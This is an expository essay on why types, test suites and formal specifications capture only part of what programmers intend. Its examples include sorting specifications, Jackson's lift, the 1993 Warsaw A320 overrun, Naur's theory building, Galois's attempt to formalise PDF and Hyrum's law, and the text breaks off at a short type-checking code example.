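# Incomplete Formalisms: How Specifications, Test Suites and Type Systems Capture Only Part of What Is Wanted

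## What types, tests and specifications say about a program

The intent behind a program is what the people who commission, write or use it want from it. Part of that intent usually exists only in someone's head, and part is still undecided. A machine can check a program only against statements written in an exact notation, and programmers rely on three kinds: types, tests and formal specifications. Each captures only part of the intent, so a program can pass every check its makers have set up and still do something they do not want.

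*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates the gap with a request to remove the duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer would keep a single copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another would drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both results fit the wording of the request, and only the person who made it can tell which was intended.

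Most programs consist of functions, which take an input and return an output. A type is a label that specifies what kind of value a piece of data can be, or what kinds a function can take and return, such as text or a list of whole numbers. In many programming languages, a type checker checks the code against these labels before it runs and rejects it if they don't match.

A test runs the function once on a chosen input and checks whether the output is correct. Whatever decides this is called the oracle. In the simplest tests, the oracle is the right answer, which the programmer has written down in advance.

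A specification is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough to check the program against. It often consists of a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the result must then satisfy. A function that looks up a name in a directory might have the precondition that the directory is in alphabetical order, and the postcondition that the entry it returns is the one for that name. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P and R usually describe general properties of the variables' values and relations between them, rather than the exact values, so a single postcondition can cover every permitted input, whereas a test covers one. A proof, if someone can find one, establishes that the program meets the postcondition on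 all those inputs.

### Checks as filters

Each check on a program acts as a filter on the set of all possible programs. MIT's software course notes *Designing Specifications* (2022) draw a specification as a region in the space of all possible implementations, with each program either inside or outside it. Wing, in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* (1990), earlier called this region the "specificand set". A plainer name is the satisfying set, which contains all the programs that a given type, test suite or specification accepts. Programs that pass two checks are in both satisfying sets, so adding a check can shrink the set of accepted programs but never enlarge it.

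The programs that the people concerned would be content with form a different set. A check is too weak if it accepts programs outside that set, and too strong if it rejects programs inside it. It can be both, as in MIT's example of a function whose whole specification is that it "opens a file named filename". This is too weak because it does not specify whether the function opens the file for reading or for writing. It is also too strong because no program can guarantee to open a file that it may lack permission to open.

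People most easily confuse weaker and stronger specifications when reasoning about preconditions. A stricter precondition makes the whole specification weaker because the program has to behave correctly on fewer inputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of faulty specifications to which this reasoning can be applied. The task is to find the leftmost position of a number in an ordered list, counting from zero, and to return −1 if the number is absent.

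- One faulty postcondition requires only that the number stand at the position returned. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 it accepts position 3 for the number 20, although the leftmost 20 is at position 1. The specification is too weak.
- Another postcondition makes no allowance for −1. When the number is absent, no answer at all can satisfy it, so the satisfying set is empty and every correct program fails. In Wing's terms the specification is inconsistent.
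- One faulty precondition demands that each number in the list be strictly larger than the one before. Lists with repeats now fall outside it, and a program may return anything it likes for them. The specification is too weak, although the fault lies in asking too much of the input.
- Another precondition fixes only the length of the list. The program must now also cope with lists in no order, and an ordinary binary search, which repeatedly halves the list and depends on the order to know which half to keep, fails the check. The specification is too strong.

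Research papers often call specifications "sound" or "complete", but they disagree on which word means what. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts no wrong behaviour, while Lahiri calls one sound if it rejects no right behaviour. Calling a specification "too weak" if it accepts wrong behaviour and "too strong" if it rejects right behaviour avoids the confusion.

"Incomplete" has another meaning in Gödel's theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, and that adding axioms does not change this. A specification that is too weak is incomplete in the sense that it lacks a condition on the program, which its author can often add.

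### Counting the functions that sort

The filters are easier to compare on a small example, a function that should sort a list of three items, each 0, 1 or 2, into ascending order. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible inputs and the same 27 possible outputs. Programs count here as one function if they give the same outputs as each other on all 27 inputs. Each input can map to any of the 27 outputs, so there are 27²⁷ possible functions, or about 4 × 10³⁸, and only one of them sorts every list correctly.

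The type "takes three items from 0, 1 and 2, returns three items from 0, 1 and 2" excludes functions that return a piece of text or a list of four items, but it does not narrow the choice any further. For example, a function that returns 2, 1, 0 for every input has the right type.

Suppose a programmer adds five tests, each giving the correct output for a different input. The function can still return any of the 27 possible lists for each of the other 22 inputs, so 27²² functions pass, about 3 × 10³¹. One of them stores the five correct answers in a table and returns 2, 1, 0 for every other list. Testing all 27 inputs would determine the function completely, but if lists may have any length, no finite number of tests is enough.

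These figures count possibilities and don't give the probability of error. Programmers don't pick a function at random from 27²² possibilities, and someone who is trying to write a sort and passes five tests has quite likely succeeded. The count measures how much of our confidence in that success must come from evidence other than the tests.

A postcondition can constrain the output for all 27 inputs. The obvious one is "the output is in order". Ten of the 27 lists are in ascending order, so each input has ten acceptable outputs and 10²⁷ functions remain. This is fewer than the five tests leave, but the remaining functions include one that always returns 0, 0, 0, which almost any single test would rule out.

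The mistake is natural and appears in published work. *OESPA* (2013), a paper on a theory of programming, observes that many people would accept "x ≤ y, x ≤ z and y ≤ z" as a specification of sorting three variables, and gives a program that satisfies the formula but whose final values are unrelated to the initial ones. *The Specification Spectrum*, an Imperial College London essay on language models and specifications, recommends replacing example tests with a general property that a tool checks on thousands of random inputs. Its property for sorting is that no item is larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because the list has no neighbouring items to compare. That function would have failed both of the example tests that the essay presents alongside the property.

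The specification lacks a clause requiring the output to have the same items as the input. On its own, this clause leaves about 1.8 × 10¹³ functions, including the one that returns every list unchanged, but together with "the output is in order" it leaves exactly one.

*Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) contains a short proof that this holds for lists of any length. If two lists are both in order and both contain exactly the items of the input, they must both begin with the smallest item. Removing that item from each leaves two ordered lists that still have the same items as each other, so their next items also match, and so on until both lists are empty.

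The wording of the clause matters. If "the same items" means only that every value in the input appears in the output and vice versa, then 0, 0, 1 may come back as 0, 1, 1. Under that reading, 18 of the 27 inputs have two acceptable outputs, so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 functions pass instead of one. *Loop invariants* (2012) rules out the extra functions by requiring each element to occur the same number of times in both lists.

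| Check | Functions left | A wrong function that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 27²⁷ ≈ 4 × 10³⁸ | Returns 2, 1, 0 for every list |
| Type and five example tests | 27²² ≈ 3 × 10³¹ | Right on the five, 2, 1, 0 on the rest |
| Output in order | 10²⁷ | Returns 0, 0, 0 for every list |
| Same items, counting repeats | ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³ | Returns the list unchanged |
| In order, same items, ignoring repeats | 262,144 | Turns 0, 0, 1 into 0, 1, 1 |
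| In order, same items, counting repeats | 1 | None |

The last row is the standard definition of correct sorting. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), which verifies sorting algorithms in the proof assistant Rocq, defines a sorting function as correct when both clauses hold for every list of natural numbers.

### What the sorting specification leaves out

Only one function meets the specification, but any number of programs compute it, and people care which one they get. One program tries arrangements of the list until it finds one that is in order. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so the user may wait a very long time. Another program stores every arrangement in memory before picking the right one. Both programs meet the specification. Wing treats response time and use of space as constraints in their own right, and notes that a correct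 answer after the deadline can be as unacceptable as a wrong answer on time.

Widely used software has had this fault. The standard for the programming language C++ requires that the number of comparisons a sort makes grow only slightly faster than the length of the list. In September 2014 a user of LLVM, an open-source compiler project, reported that its library broke this requirement, in *libc++ std::sort has O(n^2) worst case, standard mandates O(N log(N))* (2014). The report included a program that constructs bad inputs. The sort made 1,413,898 comparisons on 3,200 items and 5,264,298 on 6,400 items, for which a compliant method needs about 81,000. The report concerned only speed, so a proof that the output was in order and contained the same items would not have revealed the problem. LLVM marked the defect as fixed in November 2021. It seems to have done little harm in practice. *Changing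 std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), an engineer's account of work on the same library, reports no significant gain in speed from the repair on real workloads, though it warns that someone could exploit the slow case deliberately.

A program may also never finish. Hoare wrote that P{Q}R describes the result only "provided that the program successfully terminates", and he counted running out of storage or time among the ways to fail. His example program divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y from x. His theorem about it has no precondition, so it covers y = 0, where the subtraction never ends. The theorem is still true, because it describes the result only if the program terminates. Hoare called the property he had proved a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. Rocq avoids this problem by accepting only functions that return a result for every input.

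A specification for sorting can also leave open what happens to the original list. In the Rocq definition, a function takes one list and returns another. The sort in *Loop invariants* overwrites the list, and its postcondition compares the new contents with the old. A caller who later needs the original sequence, such as the one in which a warehouse received its orders, would still have it with the Rocq version but would lose it with the in-place sort. Both satisfy "in order, with the same items" unless the specification also states where the output goes and what happens to the input. The state of a list is even less certain when a function can fail partway through. MIT describes a function that appends the items of one list to another and stops with an error if it meets an empty item. Its specification permits any amount of copying before the error, so the caller cannot tell afterwards which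 items were copied.

The last omission changes the count, because two customers with the same surname are not interchangeable in the way that two copies of the number 1 are. If each of the three items carries a label with its starting position, lists with equal items have several correct orderings. The two-clause specification, which had left one function, now leaves 6³ × 2¹⁸, or 56,623,104. Only one of these is stable, meaning that it keeps equal records in the order they came in. *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) proves separately that its sorting functions return the same items and that the functions are stable. It also derives the consequence that people want stability for: when records are sorted by name and then by town, the names within each town are still in order.

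C++ does not require its ordinary sort to keep equal elements in their original order. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* describes an effort to replace the algorithm behind it. Tests across the company compared a program's output with a saved copy of earlier output, and many of the saved copies depended on how the old algorithm ordered ties, so tests failed even though the new sort met the specification. The author cites Hyrum's Law, the observation that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its contract promises. The engineers could not automate the repairs because they could not know which changes in output the users would have wanted. They added a debugging mode that shuffles the list before each sort, which helps expose code that relies on the order of ties early on.

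## From what people want to a written specification

Sorting is easier to specify than most tasks because its input and output are lists inside the computer. People usually want a program for its effect on something outside, such as a lift or an aircraft, which the program can reach only through sensors, switches, keyboards and screens. Someone then has to turn a wish about the world into a statement about the signals the program receives and sends. In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on requirements engineering (the study of how to establish and record what a system should achieve), set out how the wish and the statement have to fit together.

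Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the example of a lift. The wish is that passengers should get to the floors they ask for. Between that wish and a program stand three kinds of statement:

- The requirement is a condition on the world. When a passenger presses the button for a floor, the lift should come to that floor. The computer does not appear in it.
- The world assumptions are facts about the lift that hold whatever the program does. Once the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. A sensor at each floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it. When the motor goes off, a rising car travels a further 8 inches and halts.
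- The specification mentions only what the program can sense or control. It must set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the floor's sensor to come on, and switch the motor off.

This specification works because of the assumptions. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, the car travels 8 more inches, and it stops 0.25 inches short of level. If wear let the car travel 12 inches instead, it would stop 3.75 inches too high, even though the program had sent the same signals.

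### Zave and Jackson's condition

The three must satisfy the condition W, S ⊢ R, which means that the requirement R follows logically from the world assumptions W and the specification S, "with no further knowledge of the environment". (Jackson writes E, for environment, in place of W.) An argument that depends on an unstated assumption about how far the car coasts does not meet the condition until someone adds that distance to W, where an engineer can check it. Zave, in her own account of the work, says that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering has succeeded.

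Once the condition holds, programmers can work from S without knowing anything about lifts. But S can mention only events that the program shares with the world, so it cannot express some of the things people want. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The requirement is clear and easy to formalise, but no program can meet it with ordinary lift equipment. The buttons and sensors do not identify which passenger pressed a button or which one left, so the customer would have to change the lift.

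W often includes assumptions about people. Easterbrook's *What are requirements?* (2004) gives the example of a requirement that only authorised staff can enter a building. The program cannot detect who is authorised, so the specification requires it to unlock the door when someone enters a valid password. This meets the requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and nobody else learns them. That may be true in an office and false in a care home where residents who forget their passwords share them, so the same program would meet its requirement in one building and not in the other. W must also describe the world once the program is in use, and Jackson warns that new systems can change people's habits in ways that are very hard to predict.

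Easterbrook splits checking a system into four questions. Does the program satisfy the specification? Do the specification and the facts about the world together guarantee the requirements? Have we found all the relevant requirements? Have we found all the relevant facts about the world? He thinks machines could in principle answer the first two if people wrote everything down precisely enough, but that the last two always call for judgement.

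### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) says that the right main wheels touched the runway nine seconds before the left ones. The pilot tried the wheel brakes soon after the first contact, but they did not work. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, stayed locked, as did the spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and put weight on the wheels. The reversers and spoilers started working when the left wheels came down, 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The wheel brakes started working about four seconds later, when too little runway was left to stop the aircraft.

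The lock exists because reverse thrust is especially dangerous in flight. The software cannot sense directly whether the aircraft is on the ground, so it relied on the shock absorbers in the two main landing gear legs, which compress under the aircraft's weight. S below is the rule the commission's report gives for the reversers. R and W follow the way Easterbrook lays out the case.

| Letter | Statement | During the nine seconds |
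|---|---|---|
| R | Reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is on the runway, and never in flight | Not met: the aircraft was on the runway without reverse thrust |
| W | Both shock absorbers are compressed when the aircraft is on the runway, and never in flight | False: the left one was not compressed |
| S | Allow reverse thrust if both shock absorbers are compressed, and otherwise prevent it | Met |

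R does follow from W and S, so a reviewer checking the logic would have found no mistake. W was false, but only in the half about the runway. The half about flight was true, and the lock prevented reverse thrust in the air.

W describes how aircraft behave, so engineers could not have repaired it by rewriting it. Van Lamsweerde points out in *From Worlds to Machines* that engineers can negotiate or weaken a requirement but not a fact. But they can change S so that it relies on a different fact. Leyman (1996) notes in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that the later A330 and A340 needed only one main leg and the nose leg on the ground to start the braking sequence. He calculates that under this rule the sequence would have started at once at Warsaw.

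Textbook versions of the accident simplify it. Van Lamsweerde and Easterbrook both give the false assumption as "the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway", which fails when the tyres aquaplane, or ride up on a film of water. According to the commission's report, the rule for the reversers did not depend on wheel speed. The spoilers could also be released if the wheels on both main legs were turning faster than 72 knots, but for nine seconds the left wheels were not touching the runway. In Leyman's version of the rule, one main leg on the ground with its wheels up to speed was enough, which makes the water the reason the spoilers stayed in. All these accounts put the fault in W, but they disagree about which sentence of W was false.

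W was not the only thing that went wrong. The aircraft landed fast, with a strong tailwind, and at that speed the wings still carried most of its weight. Leyman modelled the landing, partly with estimated figures, to see what would have kept the aircraft within the 2,830 metres available. If the braking systems had started without delay, it would have stopped after 2,745 metres. Without aquaplaning it would have needed about 2,350 metres, and with airspeed and tailwind at the limits in Lufthansa's manual, about 2,225. He concludes that trying to isolate a single cause is not useful.

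### Four ways to lose what people want

A derivation of R from W and S takes W and R as given, so it can be flawless even when the result is not what anyone wanted. At Warsaw, this happened because an assumption about the world was false. The other possible causes are ambiguity, omission and questions that nobody has decided.

Van Lamsweerde describes a second false assumption, in a car whose software releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up. The designers assume that the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and that drivers press it exactly when they want to set off. But switching on the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the brake could release while the driver wants to stay put. He recommends that engineers take each assumption in turn and look for circumstances that would make it false. If one is both likely and serious, they change the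 assumption or add a requirement. Here they could give the driver a button to release the brake. The method works only if somebody has written the assumption down, or at least noticed that the design relies on it.

A request is ambiguous when its words allow a meaning other than the one intended. Lahiri's request to remove duplicates could mean keeping one copy of a repeated number or none. The two readings are easy to tell apart when written as postconditions. The first requires every value in the input to appear exactly once in the output, while the second requires the output to contain only the values that appeared exactly once in the input. A programmer who chooses the wrong postcondition can still prove the program correct, and the proof will not reveal the mistake.

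Single words cause the same trouble. Jackson asks whether, in a system for managing an airline, a cancelled flight is still a flight, and whether one flight can consist of two legs flown by different aircraft. He recommends basing the description on a few terms that people can apply reliably to what they observe, and defining all the others from those. For family relationships, "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define "aunt" and "second cousin". This leaves fewer words that can mislead, but people still have to agree on the basic ones.

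An omission occurs when someone knows what they want but doesn't write it down. A 2026 article published by O'Reilly describes how its author asked an AI coding tool for an app that would tell him when to leave home for his bus in Brooklyn. The app predicted the arrival time correctly, but for a bus going in the opposite direction, because he had never stated which way he was travelling. The article also gives a more serious example, a web service that lets any logged-in user delete any other user's data because nobody wrote down that only administrators may do so. The code may satisfy every written requirement, and a reviewer who has only those requirements and the code has no reason to object.

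An undecided question differs from an ambiguity because it has no answer yet. Suppose the person who asked for duplicates to be removed has explained that one copy of each number should stay. In the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, keeping the first 2 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and keeping the last gives 1, 3, 2, 4. The person may never have thought about which 2 to keep. If the programmer asks, the person has to decide, whereas asking about an ambiguity gets an answer the person already had. If nobody asks, the programmer decides, perhaps without noticing.

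Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed doubts that requirements contain the information a formal specification needs, which would make it hard to produce specifications by translating requirements documents. His talk appears in *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues' record of a September 2025 research seminar. He gave people and AI agents the same task, designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed documents but often fixed details too early, and he calls the results "specifictions". The people drew on knowledge of the context and kept reformulating the problem until its meaning settled. He describes these results as preliminary, but one would expect a translator to fix details too early when the original has a gap and the translator has to write something.

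Some decisions also cannot be made early. Easterbrook observes that users who see a first prototype usually think of new things for the system to do, and that a finished system changes the situation it was meant to improve. More careful writing does not always help, because some questions are still undecided when the specification is written. Whether any amount of care could remove all four kinds of loss is a separate question.

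### How often failures begin here

People often claim that most serious failures start with the requirements, but the evidence is weaker than the claim. Van Lamsweerde writes that people have repeatedly recognised poor requirements as the major cause of overruns, delays and disappointed users, but the three works he cites date from 1976 to 1987. Jackson points to a published collection of computer failures that contains many cases where the software met its specification and the outcome was still bad. The collection shows that such failures happen, but not what share of all failures they make up.

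The O'Reilly article takes its figure for security from Gary McGraw's book *Software Security* (2006), which attributes roughly 50% of security defects to design flaws and the rest to coding mistakes. The article treats the design flaws as departures from intent that no tool can find by reading code alone. But a design can also violate a clearly written requirement, so missing or misunderstood requirements could account for well under half of security defects.

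The article cites as support a 2024 study by Charoenwet and colleagues, who ran five code-scanning tools on 815 real changes that had contributed to vulnerabilities. The tools missed 22% of them entirely. That figure measures how much the tools detect, and a tool can miss an ordinary coding mistake as easily as a violation of an unstated rule. The article's examples make it plausible that a substantial share of security defects begin before anyone writes code, but the numbers do not establish how large that share is. The article's author also has an interest in a high figure, because he has built a tool that derives requirements for AI systems to check code against.

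Any count also depends on how the researchers assign causes. Leyman counts as a cause anything whose correction would have prevented the accident or reduced the harm. By that definition, the braking rule, the crew's decisions and the conditions at the airfield all caused the Warsaw accident. If a survey allows only one cause per failure, the researchers have to choose one, and the percentage they attribute to requirements will partly reflect how they choose. Likewise, in the deletion example, the same code would count as a programming error if someone had written the rule about administrators in a document that the programmer overlooked.

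## Whether a specification can be complete

An author can remove an ambiguity or fill in an omission once somebody has noticed it. But several writers argue that some part of the intent will be missing however careful the author is. They give different reasons, which apply to different kinds of program.

### Smith's argument from models

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat discounted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

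Smith reasons that designers first form a model of the world, which keeps some features and ignores the rest. Some traffic lights, for example, rely on a model in which a vehicle is anything with enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so they miss bicycles. Programmers then write both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof shows only that the two agree, which Smith would rather call "relative consistency" than correctness. Nobody at Thule had thought of the moon, so a specification would probably have left it out too, and the proof would still have succeeded.

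Jackson's framework already allows for false assumptions about the world, and Smith gives a reason to think that more effort cannot rule them out. A model has to omit details to be useful, but the program acts in the real world, where all those details are present. He imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 °C, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A flimsy plastic bag could meet those terms if it were cold enough, and so could a refrigerator that hurls objects at whoever opens the door. The contract is also too strict, because a good refrigerator breaches it when unplugged. The buyer can add a clause for each case that comes to mind, but cannot know when the list is complete.

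Smith's argument rules out any guarantee that a specification is complete, but it doesn't establish that every specification lacks something people want, because most of what a model ignores is irrelevant. In Smith's example, a model for prescribing drugs loses nothing by ignoring the patient's taste in music. He also treats mathematics as a special case, since its subject matter already consists of models. No fact about the physical world can make the definition of sorting wrong, but a sorting program still has to run on a real machine. The newsletter Computer Things describes informal proofs of binary search that assumed integers of unlimited size, although many programming languages limit the size of integers.

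For programs that act on the world, Smith trusts a record of reliable use more than proof. A simulation is no substitute, because its makers build it from the same kind of model. In *Limiting Program Verification*, a reply to Smith, Ladkin (1996) likewise observes that people learned of some of the subtler failures on record only through experience.

### What programmers know and documents lack

Naur (1985) argues in *Programming as Theory Building* that an essential part of any program exists only in its programmers' heads. Programmers who know a program well have what he calls a theory of it. They can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports, justify why the part is written as it is, and work out how to change the program when the activity changes. Naur holds that no document can contain this knowledge.

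One of his two cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a compiler, and group B had to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from group A, but several of the major changes it proposed were patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Each time, group A immediately saw the problem and found a simple solution within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

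The other case is a 200,000-line system for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it had worked with it since the design stage, and they diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code. Groups who ran it at particular sites had documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly had problems that the installers could easily solve.

In both cases, documents failed to convey knowledge. By Naur's own account, group A's documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B failed to use, so capable readers had the information but did not see how it applied. Naur makes the stronger claim that rebuilding a theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible", and for this he relies on an analogy. To change a program well, someone has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and Naur thinks nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules,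 any more than the resemblances between faces or between tastes of wine. But he also says that attempts at revival may produce a theory that differs from the original. A different theory might still be good enough to maintain the program.

Group B mainly missed how to extend the compiler, and its patched version might still have translated every program correctly. A specification of the compiler's output would then accept both the patched version and the clean one. People want programs that are easy to change, but this is hard to write as a postcondition because it depends on changes nobody has asked for yet.

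### The attempt to formalise PDF

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, which verifies software for clients, describes a more everyday obstacle. Most systems have many partial specifications that contradict each other. When asked for a specification, clients have offered a two-slide presentation, a 7,000-page document in semi-structured prose, or both. When Galois found that a system departed from its specification, the client would reply that it didn't matter, or that the team had changed the rule six months earlier. When Galois asked whether the specification should allow some behaviour, clients often had not thought about it.

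The PDF document format has a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it, but two of these programs can interpret the same faulty file in different ways. When a file won't open, users tend to blame the program they are opening it with, even if another program wrote the file badly. Makers of PDF readers therefore try to repair faulty files, and each reader does so slightly differently.

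Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF for SafeDocs, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, and designed a new language for it. The specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what the team thought they should do. In a large collection of PDF files, the team could identify some that followed the standard closely and some that attackers had deliberately malformed, but it could not say whether most of the files were good or bad.

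The essay concludes that a precise and coherent specification of PDF seems impossible today. A precise specification could require PDF readers to reject every file that departs even slightly from the standard, but it would be too strong for people who need to open the files they have. A specification that accepted whatever any existing reader accepts would let in malicious files, and it would still have to settle what a faulty file means when readers interpret it differently. There is no agreement on these questions, and the makers of PDF readers have little reason to become stricter on their own.

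### Where specifications work well

The same essay names four kinds of software for which formal verification has succeeded: compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (which work out the structure of a text or file) and microkernels (minimal operating-system cores). It says that the most useful formal specifications often share five traits:

- They are mathematically clean, meaning that fairly simple mathematical notions are enough to write them.
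- They are easy to reason about, so people or tools can use them to understand the system.
- They are encapsulated. The system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
- Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match them.
- They are stable, so small changes to the system do not require large changes to the specification.

A compiler fits this description well. It should translate a program without changing what the program does, and that requirement stays the same when someone makes the compiler faster. The requirement is short, but it relies on exact definitions of both languages, which may be long, and a compiler proved to meet it can still fail in parts the proof does not cover. Smith's objection has less force here because people define programming languages, unlike the sky over Greenland. But belonging to a favoured category is not enough.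 Reading a PDF file is a parsing task, yet it lacks the agreement that the fourth trait calls for.

The essay suggests that verifying a system with a good specification is "not difficult, merely expensive", and predicts that AI will make proofs much cheaper. Verification would then spread quickly through compilers and microkernels, but stop at systems that lack good specifications. The essay also notes that today's specification tools took half a century to develop, so people may become able to specify more systems.

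It may also be possible to specify parts of a system when its overall purpose cannot be specified. Panchekha, who works on formal specifications of web page layouts, describes a University of Washington project to verify the software of a neutron therapy machine. Nobody knows enough about the world to prove that the machine cures cancer, but a proof can establish that the beam turns on and off when it should. Similarly, a formula cannot yet define an attractive page, but it can require the footer to have three columns of links on the left. The designer must still judge whether those columns help to make the page attractive.

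### Is a detailed specification already code?

A specification that left nothing open might seem to be a program already. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post by Gabriella Gonzalez on the blog Haskell for all, argues this against people who hope to write specifications and leave the coding to AI agents. The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project that coordinates coding agents. Its developers suggest that users have an agent build it from a prose specification. Gonzalez finds that much of this specification is effectively code. It lists data fields, gives formulas for waiting times, and sets out whole procedures step by step in a notation close to a programming language.

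The document is one sixth as long as OpenAI's own code for Symphony. Gonzalez asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to build Symphony from the document in Haskell. The resulting program had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty code repository.

A single trial cannot show whether the specification lacked detail or the agent failed to follow it. Gonzalez also cites YAML, a data format that most implementations do not follow completely, although it has an extremely detailed specification and its own test suite. This is evidence that programmers make mistakes with detailed specifications, but not that the specification has gaps, since calling an implementation wrong relies on the specification to define what is right.

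Some precise specifications are far shorter than any practical program that meets them. Smith's specification for a milk round is to deliver once to each store by the shortest total route, and the hard part is finding that route. He also specifies factoring a number C with the postcondition A × B = C. Given 14, a program can meet this by answering 1 and 14, and excluding 1 still permits −1 and −14. Requiring A and B to be whole numbers greater than 1 removes both faults, but then no answer exists for 7, so the specification also needs the precondition that C is a whole number greater than 1 and not prime. The repaired specification fits on one line, and anyone can check an answer with one multiplication. But if C is the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes, no publicly known method will find them on ordinary computers in a practical time.

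In a sense, such a specification is still code, because a computer can test each possible answer against the postcondition until one passes. For sorting, the resulting program tries every arrangement of the list, which is very slow. Programmers contribute a faster method, and often there are several. Panchekha lists seven methods of computing the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and all seven meet the same three-clause definition.

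Gonzalez's claim is more convincing for Symphony, where few of the details follow from a general principle. After a task first fails, Symphony waits 10 seconds before trying again, and it doubles the wait after each further failure, up to a default limit of five minutes. No principle makes 10 seconds right and 8 seconds wrong, so if the figure matters, someone has to write it down. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices have about a million (2²⁰) combinations. To single out any one of them, a document generally needs as much information as twenty yes-or-no answers, whether it is in English or Haskell. A specification can be much shorter than the code if one statement settles many choices at once, as "in order" does for sorting, or if it leaves choices to the programmer.

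### Gaps left on purpose

Specification writers often leave implementation choices open deliberately. For example, a routine that saves a record to a database may also write to a log and search for the right database adapter, but a high-level specification may not need to mention those steps. Computer Things describes high-level design specifications as models of a system that omit the implementation details its requirements do not depend on. Omitting these details makes the design easier to examine and lets programmers change them later.

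Other gaps are accidental. The author may have overlooked something, or know what is wanted but be unable to express it. Computer Things gives the example of text that looks aligned to people. Five vertical bars and five capital Ms have the same number of characters, but their widths differ in many fonts.

A reader may be unable to tell whether a gap in a specification is accidental or deliberate. Smith's refrigerator contract, as he first states it, mentions neither colour nor flying objects, so it allows any colour and also allows flying objects. The buyer may be happy to let the supplier choose the colour, but certainly did not mean to permit flying objects. An author can make a deliberate gap visible by stating that the choice is open.

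Users may still come to rely on one particular choice, as Hyrum's law predicts. The law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is a rule of thumb from experience and doesn't specify how many users it takes for this to happen. The book *Software Engineering at Google* compares it to entropy because engineers can limit the effects of both but never eliminate them.

Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93* describes how users came to rely on details of Google's GoodFastHash despite a warning in the code comments that the algorithm might change. The function turns data into numbers so that a program can look the data up quickly. Tests depended on the order in which tables built with the function returned their contents, and some production systems used its results as permanent labels for stored data. These uses held back improvements to the function.

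A gap can also cause trouble when users switch between two products that both meet the specification. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* gives the example of a database query that sorts rows by their first column only. The database systems PostgreSQL and MySQL return rows with the same value in that column in different orders. Both answers are correct, but a test that compares the output with a saved copy from one system would fail on the other.

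*Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* recommends randomising behaviour that a specification leaves open so that nobody can rely on it, or specifying it if leaving it open brings no benefit. For example, LLVM has a debugging mode that shuffles lists before sorting them. According to LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization*, the aim is to leave LLVM free to introduce new sorting algorithms. On most systems the shuffle changes from one run to the next, so a test that depends on the order of tied elements will sometimes pass and sometimes fail. But users can depend on randomness too. Google's book reports that some code uses the varying order of hash tables as an inefficient source of random numbers, and would break if the order became fixed.

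Hyrum's law means that a specification can contain everything its author wanted and still omit things that users later come to want, perhaps without realising it. To protect every user, the author would have to specify all observable behaviour, including speed, and Gonzalez's claim would then be nearly true. Galois encounters a similar problem with old systems whose only specification is the system itself, so that any change counts as a violation. Most authors would rather keep some freedom to improve the program, so they must decide which of their users' habits to protect.

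## Type systems: what a type checker guarantees and what it leaves open

Types say much less about a program than the specifications discussed so far, but far more programmers use them. A compiler can check them in seconds, and what it establishes holds for every input. Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, use a three-line function that shows how a checker works:

```
function addNumbers(x: number, y: number) {
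  return x + y;
}
```

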